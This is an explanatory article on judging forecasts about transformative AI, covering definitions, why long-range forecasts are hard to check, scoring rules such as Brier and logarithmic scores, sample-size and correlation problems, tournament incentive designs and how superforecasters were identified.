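# How to evaluate forecasters' skill at judging predictions about transformative AI

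## What is being judged when someone assesses a forecast about transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Foundations and governments have to decide now how seriously to take this prospect, and they rely largely on forecasts, so they need to judge whether to trust them. In weather, sport or elections, people can do this fairly easily by comparing a forecaster's earlier forecasts with what happened. But most forecasts about transformative AI can't be checked for decades, and some can never be checked, so the people who assess them need other grounds for deciding whether to trust them.

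Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI in two ways for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The first definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second lists developments that would probably meet the first: AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI that can do, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of world wages; or surveillance, weapons or other AI technology that drives the transition directly. Karnofsky conceded that this longer definition was still "far from precise". A system can qualify without resembling a human mind, which distinguishes transformative AI from artificial general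 intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Readers tend to think Karnofsky's definition describes a smaller change than it does. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to much milder change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four published definitions, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes separating three levels: lasting change in one domain, as nuclear weapons brought to war; change across many sectors, as electricity brought; and change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Only the last matches Karnofsky's meaning. If one forecaster gives 40% to "transformative AI by 2040" and another gives 5%, they may disagree about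 AI or only about what the term means, and an assessor has to find out which before comparing their forecasts.

### What a probability forecast claims

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. This is a probability forecast, a statement of how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, a 10% forecast has not failed, because it left a 90% chance of that outcome. The arrival of transformative AI in 2035 would not prove the forecast right either, and a forecaster who had given 60% would have done better.

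Probabilities can be tested only over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they give 10% happens. In a field where one event in ten happens, a forecaster who gives every event 10% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A useful forecaster also shows discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't.

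Karnofsky's "at least" makes his forecast less precise, because someone who privately believes 12% and someone who privately believes 50% could both have written his sentence. A numerical lower bound is still much better than words alone. Philip Tetlock, the political psychologist behind much of the research on forecasting tournaments, tells a story, also found in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. An adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance", meaning 25%, and President Kennedy took it to mean better odds.

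### Making a forecast, judging a forecast, judging an argument

Karnofsky made a forecast when he arrived at his 10%. A reader deciding how much weight to give that number is judging someone else's forecast. She can do this without making her own, by looking at his record, what he stood to gain, and how far he departs from other informed people. Another reader might ignore Karnofsky and assess the reasoning, asking whether the premises are true and whether 10% follows from them. People who talk about "good judgment about AI" usually don't distinguish these three tasks, but the tasks draw on different evidence, and someone who does one well may not do the others well. A lucky guess can rest on a silly argument, and a careful model can produce a bad number because one input was wrong.

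Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) rely on a version of this distinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic: reasoning from similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents; deriving the probability from a trustworthy model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts; or offering a subjective probability and pointing to his record. The sceptic can examine the argument behind the first two, but the third requires her to trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three for the risk of human extinction from AI, because no past event is similar enough, nobody has an adequate theory, and skill at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting such a different event.

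Some models do exist. For example, several estimates of the computing power that AGI would need assume it would take about as many computations as a human brain, and an assessor can dispute that assumption without knowing who made it. Narayanan and Kapoor would insist on this kind of scrutiny in public policy, because they think a government should give its citizens the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number. They are less strict about companies and other private decision-makers, for whom a trusted forecaster may be enough. Whether to assess the reasoning or the forecaster therefore depends partly on who will use the forecast.

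People sometimes assess a forecast by judging the forecaster. Karnofsky wrote that his view drew on a large number of undocumented conversations, many of them with three AI researchers who were close friends, and that he could not realistically aim to be very convincing in print. Outsiders cannot examine much of his argument, so they have to judge Karnofsky himself.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want to measure the quality of people's questions, explanations and policy proposals as well as the accuracy of their forecasts. Where no outcome is available, they suggest intersubjective measures, which compare a forecaster's answers with other people's instead of with the event.

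### Why ordinary checking fails

Assessors learn from resolved questions, those whose outcomes are known, and they have few with a long forecast horizon, the time between a forecast and its outcome. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. Forecasters had rarely stated probabilities, and in most cases there was no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the correct forecasts had been difficult. The best-run modern tournaments do not fill this gap. In the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, most forecasts were made one to six months ahead.

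Forecasters also get little practice with long-range questions. Sempere (2023), a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that nobody can go through many rounds of predicting, checking and improving on questions that take decades to resolve. He also suspects habits that work on short-range questions, such as expecting things to change slowly, could mislead forecasters on long-range ones.

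Forecasts of events that happen once or never are especially hard to score. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. The catastrophe takes 50 years to come on average, and until it does, the people who say 0% have the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They estimate that, under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the other to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the difference in accuracy does. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation on the same assumptions gives about a hundred thousand forecasts, still far too many for one person's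 record. If the event is human extinction, nobody remains to do the scoring. Sempere notes that even good outcomes undermine the incentives, because a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to a winner who already has it.

Vague forecasts are hard to assess at any time horizon. Muehlhauser cites a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well only on IQ tests, so nobody can mark the forecast right or wrong even though 2000 is long past. Specialists still use terms loosely, and one of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI". Karnofsky's forecast has a date, but Open Philanthropy has explained that it did not necessarily expect the full transformation to be visible by then, only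 that AI developments might have more or less locked it in, just as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. An assessor in 2036 would then have to make another forecast, about what had become inevitable, to judge the original one.

Finally, a forecast may change what it predicts. Suppose respected forecasters give a 30% chance of an AI disaster, governments act on the warning, and no disaster comes. It is impossible to tell from the outcome whether the forecast was wrong or helped prevent a disaster. Forecasters could instead estimate the probability of disaster if nobody takes precautions, but Sempere observes that this question cannot be resolved once somebody does.

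### Turning a vague claim into a checkable question

The claim that AI will transform the world economy this century is too vague to be proved right or wrong. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question: by 2100, will the world's real GDP in some year exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported for any earlier full year? This version has a measurable quantity, a threshold and a deadline. Using the highest earlier year, rather than just the previous year, keeps a rebound from a slump from counting as a transformation.

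The more precise wording no longer mentions AI, so a breakthrough in energy could produce a "yes". The answer would be "no" if AI upended warfare or politics without 15% growth.

*‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends that question writers use Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. The question of whether an AI will show a goal that humans did not supply fails, because she would have to ask what counts as a goal. Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, calls resolution criteria, the rules for how and when a question resolves, the backbone of any forecasting question. Rethink Priorities, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, advises writers to pick an authoritative source that will still exist when the question resolves, think through borderline cases,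 and have a fall-back. This advice matters even for precise forecasts. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1967 forecast for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

When no statistic can settle a question, its writers can appoint judges. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported asking its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 80%.

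A vote of this kind resolves the question, but it makes the forecast about what a group of people will say. Even careful researchers can overlook this. On another LEAP question, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say, by 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The institute first reported this as a probability and changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

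### Who forecasts, and who judges

Superforecasters, a label from the Good Judgment Project, are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on world events in the near future. People question whether this undisputed record is relevant to forecasts about AI decades from now.

Domain experts are chosen for their first-hand knowledge of the technology, regardless of their forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a belief that AI can change the world is one of the main motives for becoming an AI researcher, so these experts may be biased. The choice between experts and superforecasters can affect the forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed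 their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Crowd ranking uses many people's judgments to rank forecasts or forecasters. People may vote, compare forecasts in pairs or nominate peers, or the organiser may rank forecasters by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's view. That view is often an aggregate forecast, a single number computed from many forecasts, such as their median. Aggregation does not remove an error that most of the crowd shares.

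An expert panel is a small, selected group that assesses forecasts by a set procedure, which may include discussion. The organisers sometimes test members first on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn, and give more weight to the assessments of members who do well.

### The research agenda of 2020

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists in AI forecasting what their field should work on. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the replies between rounds. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 replied, and 12 of those rated the resulting questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest for importance, at 4.62. The question of how effective long-term forecasting can be scored 4.10 for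 importance, but its 2.13 for feasibility was the lowest score any question received.

The ranking is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Participants could skip items, and only eight rated the importance of validation. The runner-up, how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers, scored 4.54, which is no real difference with so few raters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe validation as the most feasible question, but in their table it scores 3.84 for feasibility, well below the 4.31 for how to aggregate and report metrics. The sample was also self-selected, and five of the 15 respondents had published nothing on the topic and had worked on building forecasting platforms.

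Given that membership, forecasting tournaments surprisingly scored only 2.99 for importance as a method, and calibration training scored lowest of all the methods, at 2.79. Two years later, a tournament produced what Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of such forecasting, call the most elaborate and well-executed exercise in forecasting existential risk.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted forecasts more than five years ahead as long-term. They recommended studies running five to ten years, preferably with people who had already shown an aptitude for forecasting, and suggested testing whether forecasters who are well calibrated on short- and medium-term questions are also well calibrated on long-term ones. They left open whether near-term progress in AI could be used to validate a long-range forecast before its date arrives.

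## How is a forecaster scored once the outcome is known?

Some questions about AI resolve within months, such as whether a model will reach a given benchmark score by the end of the year. An assessor can then use a scoring rule to calculate a score from the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome. This calculation is easy, but judging the forecaster's skill from a set of scores is much harder, because luck can outweigh skill until hundreds of questions have been scored, and the outcomes of many AI questions depend on the same underlying cause.

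### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Write *q* for the stated probability and *x* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score on one question is

$$B = (q - x)^2$$

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Published figures follow different conventions, so they need checking before anyone compares them. Tournaments usually double the number, as Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, points out, while MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

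The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

$$L = \ln q \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad L = \ln(1-q) \ \text{ if it does not}$$

The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and her average stays at minus infinity however well she forecasts later.

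Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects to score best by stating what she believes. Many rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six could raise her average score from 0.72 to 0.80 by answering 5% instead of her honest 17%.

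To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *q*. Her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

She can't affect the first term. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting honestly. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1−*p*) ln(1−*q*). Its slope in *q* is (*p*−*q*)/(*q*(1−*q*)), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so her expected score is highest at *q* = *p*.

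The two rules differ most on surprises. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2% and another gives it 9%.

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Log score if the event happens | −3.91 | −2.41 |
| Log score if it doesn't | −0.02 | −0.09 |

If the event happens, the forecasters who said 2% and 9% both get bad Brier scores, and their scores differ by only 0.13. That is about twice the gap between forecasts of 50% and 57%, another seven-point difference. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.50, more than eleven times the gap between 50% and 57%, because the logarithmic score depends on ratios and 9% is four and a half times 2%. A third forecaster who had said 0.02% would get a Brier score of 0.9996, hardly worse than the 2% forecaster's, but a much worse log score of −8.52.

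The Brier and log scores can rank the same two forecasters differently. If one forecaster gives 2% and another gives 9% to each of 100 questions, and five of the events happen, the 2% forecaster has a slightly better average Brier score (0.0484 against 0.0491), but the 9% forecaster has a slightly better average log score (−0.210 against −0.215). The observed rate of 5% is closer to 2% in percentage points but closer to 9% as a ratio.

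Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Anyone interested in small chances of an AI catastrophe has the same reason to prefer them. However, under logarithmic scoring, one confident forecast that turns out wrong can outweigh a long record of good ones. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

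The Brier and logarithmic scores also differ on questions with several possible answers. In MacKay's football example, one person gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The first person gets the better Brier score despite giving the win a lower probability, because the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. MacKay finds this rather unfair. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the actual outcome.

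### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score mixes the forecaster's calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the questions, and it is possible to separate them. Put the questions into groups by the probability the forecaster stated. Let *f* be the share of all *N* events that happened, and let group *k* contain *N*ₖ questions with a stated probability of *q*ₖ, of which a share *f*ₖ happened. Then

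$$B = f(1-f) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (f_k - f)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (q_k - f_k)^2$$

The first term is the base uncertainty, which is the score of someone who gave every question the overall frequency. The second measures discrimination, or how far the groups differ from one another in what actually happened, and it lowers the score. The third is the calibration error. (Within one group the average squared error is *f*ₖ(1−*f*ₖ) + (*q*ₖ−*f*ₖ)², by the same algebra as before, and averaging over the groups gives the formula.)

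Suppose four forecasters judge the same 100 questions, of which 50 resolve "yes". Three of them sort the questions identically into 40 unlikely events, 20 toss-ups and 40 likely events, and differ only in the probability they assign to each group. Eight of the unlikely events, ten of the toss-ups and 32 of the likely events happen. The fourth forecaster gives every question a 50% probability.

| Probabilities used | Base uncertainty | Discrimination (subtract) | Calibration error (add) | Brier score |
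|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.178 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.186 |
| 0%, 50%, 100% | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.210 |

The forecaster who says 0% and 100% is badly overconfident but still scores better than the one who gives every event 50%. (Under the logarithmic rule, she would score minus infinity.) Her error is also easier to correct, because a reader who knows her habits can treat her 100% as 80%, whereas the other forecaster's answers give the reader no way to rank the events by likelihood.

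Base uncertainty makes it misleading to compare raw scores from different sets of questions. If only one event in ten happens, someone who always says 10% scores 0.09, half the best (lowest) score in the table, despite showing no discrimination. Analysts often divide by a baseline to get a skill score, 1 − *B*/*B*(baseline), which is 0 for a forecaster no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. MacKay warns that this can make the scoring rule improper when the baseline comes from the results of the same questions, and concludes that scores from different tournaments can't be compared fairly.

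A short record can also make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If such a forecaster gives 50% to each of ten independent events, exactly five will happen only about a quarter of the time.

### Forecasters who answer different questions

On most platforms people choose which questions to answer, so one forecaster may have a good score because she picked easy ones. The simplest correction is to compare her with the other people who answered the same question. Metaculus does this with its Peer score. If *p* is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and *p*ᵢ are the probabilities that the *N* other forecasters gave it, then

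$$\text{Peer score} = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln p - \ln p_i\right)$$

If a third person who said 30% joins the two who said 2% and 9%, and the event happens, the Peer scores are −211 for the 2% forecast, +15 for the 9% forecast and +196 for the 30% forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are +21, +9 and −30, in the same order. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so a question that surprised everybody doesn't lower the average. But each score depends on the other forecasters, so mediocre forecasts earn positive scores when the others are weak and negative scores when they are strong.

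Timing matters as well, since most questions get easier as their deadline approaches. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question and counts the time before the first forecast as zero. Questions of the form "will this happen by 2030?", which are common in AI, can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. If scoring stopped at an early "yes", forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later, so the time left until the deadline needs to count as zero too. Metaculus gives the example of a man who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if he keeps his job, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. If scoring stops when he is fired, honest forecasts earn 36 points on average, while starting near 100% earns 68. When the rest of the year counts as zero, honest forecasts earn 56 and starting near 100% earns 48.

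Item response models, which psychologists developed for educational tests, go further and estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together. In the standard version, the chance that person *j* answers question *i* correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where *θ*ⱼ is the person's ability, *b*ᵢ the question's difficulty and *a*ᵢ how sharply the question separates strong from weak. Take two people whose abilities lie half a unit above and half a unit below a question's difficulty. If *a* is 2, their chances of success are 73% and 27%, and the result is informative. If *a* is 0.2, the chances are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the result reveals almost nothing about either of them.

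In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues adapt the idea to numerical forecasts by 1,194 people. They divide each error by the quantity's historical standard deviation, so that errors on petrol prices and percentages can be compared. They model the spread of a person's errors as proportional to e^(−*aθ*), where *θ* is the person's ability, so the spread shrinks as ability rises. When *a* is 1, the spread for someone one unit above average ability is 37% of the average person's. They report that the ability estimates predict accuracy on other questions well.

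I would expect this model to have trouble with AI, however.

For each question, the model includes a shared error meant to account for surprises nobody could foresee. A person gets the highest ability estimate when her forecasts match those the model predicts people will give, which may differ from the actual outcome. If nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, the few who get it right look like outliers.

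### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

MacKay imagines a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a rival who is always ten percentage points off. Suppose each event has a 50% chance. The perfect forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25 every time. The rival says 60% and scores 0.16 or 0.36 with equal chance, which averages 0.26. The difference in skill changes the average score by 0.01 per question, while luck moves the rival's score on each question 0.10 above or below its average.

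The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is 0.01, the same size as the effect of skill, and the rival still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead. After 400 questions the chance is 2%. On the same assumptions, a rival who is off by *d* falls two standard deviations behind after about 4/*d*² questions. That is 100 questions for an error of 20 percentage points and 1,600 for an error of five.

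For rarer events, the number of questions needed depends on which forecaster is right. When one forecaster says 2% and another says 9%, the number is roughly 65 if the true probability is 2% and roughly 270 if it is 9%.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so MacKay also gives a test that doesn't need them. If two people's forecasts typically differ by *δ* (the root-mean-square difference), then over *n* questions the gap between their average Brier scores varies by luck with a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*n*. For forecasts that differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, this is 0.01, so a gap above 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference. But if one of the two forecasters gave the true probabilities, the expected gap would be only 0.01, so the test would miss the difference about five times in six after 100 questions.

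MacKay won his department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002, and he concludes that he was probably lucky. Metaculus had the same problem when it first tried ranking people by average Peer score. The top places went to forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions and who, Metaculus says, "got extremely lucky". When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. If a forecaster has answered fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus now adds scores of zero until the record reaches 40. This keeps the luckiest newcomers out of the top places, though 40 is still a small number by MacKay's standard.

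### Forty questions that are worth three

All these figures assume that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next. If the luck is correlated, extra questions add less information than they seem to. Suppose *ρ* is the correlation between any two questions in the gap between the two forecasters' scores. The variance of their average gap over *n* questions is then 1+(*n*−1)*ρ* times what it would be if the questions were independent, so the effective number of independent questions is

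$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions is 40/12.7, or about three. Asking more questions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. A thousand questions with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 3.3 independent ones. The correlation would have to be below 0.0025 for the effective number to reach the 400 independent questions in MacKay's example.

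In the extreme case, every question is a copy of the first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) use this case in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* to prove that no contest design can reliably find the best forecaster for every possible pattern of outcomes, no matter how many questions it includes.

Questions about AI can come close to this. One forecaster might expect rapid progress and another slow progress when they answer 40 questions about benchmark scores, the length of tasks AI can complete, chip sales and AI companies' revenue. If progress turns out to be rapid, the first forecaster will score better on most of the 40. Much of her record will then come from being right about one thing, the pace of AI progress, which she may have had good reasons to expect or may have guessed.

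Rewording some questions so that rapid progress makes the answer "no" does not change the scores, because both scoring rules treat "yes" and "no" alike. It would help to include questions, such as ones about regulation or which company will lead, on which the two forecasters disagree for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. Tournament organisers can also give related questions less weight, as Metaculus does when it finds that questions are highly correlated.

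Correlation between questions also affects the error bars on published results. When Metaculus analysed its community's forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the Brier score was 0.207. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated community did worse than this nearly a quarter of the time. But the simulated questions resolved independently, so the real range of scores due to luck is probably wider. Metaculus notes that a basic mistake about something like access to hardware could spoil forecasts on more important questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

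### Why the winner may not be among the best

It is easier to tell which of two forecasters is better than to find the best of hundreds. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each contestant missed the true probability by that amount, upwards or downwards at random. The better of two forecasters usually won, and someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with an error of 15 about 78% of the time.

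In the full tournament, however, the winner was most often somewhere around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won.

The best forecaster may not win a large contest, because the best forecasters all say nearly the same thing and get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters score worse on average, but their forecasts are scattered, and among so many people a few will happen to err towards the actual outcome on most of the questions. Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster's total is exactly 25, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and someone who says 30% or 70% has an expected total of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. With hundreds of contestants, somebody will probably beat their expected total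 by three standard deviations and win with about 23, which the perfect forecaster cannot reach.

The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous made everybody less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters became more likely to win, though the winners were still less concentrated at the top than one might guess. He thinks his least realistic assumption is that contestants' errors are independent. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Shared errors could make contests on AI more or less reliable. There would be fewer independent chances for a lucky winner, but if the pace of progress was a surprise, whoever had the most extreme view in the right direction would win.

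A single win is therefore weak evidence of skill, much weaker than repeated success. Aldous suggests scrutinising the practice of picking out each year's top performers, but he also quotes the Good Judgment Project's finding that its superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions for two further years. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

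### Prizes that reward exaggeration

If only the winner gets a prize, forecasters have a reason to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who wants to come first doesn't care about her average score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% while the other still says 90%, she wins if the event happens, so she believes her chance of winning is 80%.

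People do behave like this. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the company that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes. Someone in the lead has the opposite incentive. Towards the end of his World Cup tournament, MacKay made his forecasts more cautious to protect his position, and found they had become almost identical to those of the colleague in second place, who had been copying the bookmakers. Requiring all forecasts in advance prevents late changes like this, but it doesn't stop people from exaggerating at the start.

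The purest solution is to pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score. Metaculus compromises by dividing prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, with nothing for negative totals. It calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Questions that all depend on the pace of AI are not independent, so a forecaster might gain by betting heavily on one scenario.

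Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, a contest cannot make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is a lottery, which they call ELF. With *n* contestants and one event, contestant *i* wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)$$

where *R*ᵢ is her score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 − (*q*−*x*)², and *R̄*₋ᵢ is the average score of the others. Her chance of winning rises in step with her own score, so she should maximise her expected score, which means being honest. In the example, the 80% forecaster gives herself a 50.5% chance of the prize if she tells the truth and 49.4% if she says 95%.

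The method's weakness, also visible in those two numbers, is that skill makes little difference to who wins. With *n* entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 300 forecasters would win at most one time in 150. For tournaments with many events, the same researchers propose I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but this result and the incentive for honesty both require the events to be independent.

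Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, object that lotteries add more luck to contests that already have too much. They cite Frongillo and colleagues' finding that the number of events needed to identify the best of *n* forecasters grows like *n* log *n* with a lottery, compared with log *n* in an ordinary contest in which everyone forecasts honestly. They know of no important competition that has adopted a lottery.

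WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", scores forecasts against a less noisy standard than the outcome. To score one person on one question, the organiser finds which of the other forecasters did best on the remaining questions. The average of their forecasts on the original question becomes the target, and the person's score is the squared difference between her forecast and that target. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens anyway. A forecaster who said 6% would get a very poor Brier score of 0.88, but if the best of her peers averaged 4%, her WOMAC score would be 0.0004.

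Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two sets of real forecasts. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions, and the other from a US government forecasting programme, with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored forecasters on a random selection of questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten others. In both sets, WOMAC scores predicted this accuracy better than ordinary scores. In the blog contest, the number of competitors made little difference.

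This is good evidence that the method reduces noise, but the case that it rewards honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that scoring people against the true probabilities would make honesty an equilibrium under certain assumptions, meaning that nobody could gain by lying while the rest were honest. They do not prove this for WOMAC, which uses an estimate of those probabilities. They also assume that questions are independent, and suggest scoring related ones in separate clusters when that assumption fails. If 40 questions about AI all depend on the pace of progress, the "most accurate" peers will be the people who guessed the pace correctly, and everyone else's score will depend on how closely they agree with those people.

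## Which abilities go with accurate forecasting, and can a short test find them?

It can take hundreds of resolved questions to establish that someone forecasts well, so researchers have looked for quicker signs of skill. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gave reasons to doubt that expertise is one of them. Tetlock collected probability forecasts from political experts over many years and found that simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better on average. The experts who did best tended to combine many partial explanations. Tetlock called them foxes, and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea.

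### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It was one of five university teams in a series of tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournaments had 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could revise their answers until a question closed. The researchers averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open, then compared it with other people's scores on that question.

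After each season of about nine months, the project took the 2% of its forecasters with the best scores that season, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. It used no other criterion, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*.

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. At that correlation, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average should finish about 1.3 above average the following year, because luck contributed to the first result. Yet the superforecasters kept their lead for two further years, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Promotion may have helped them, since they now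 worked alongside other excellent forecasters and had a title to live up to. Their later scores therefore probably overstate how accurate they would have been alone.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) summarises earlier studies of the project, which found that its accurate forecasters did better on intelligence tests, particularly tests of quantitative reasoning and of the habit of checking a first answer. They were also more open-minded, knew more about politics and revised their forecasts more often.

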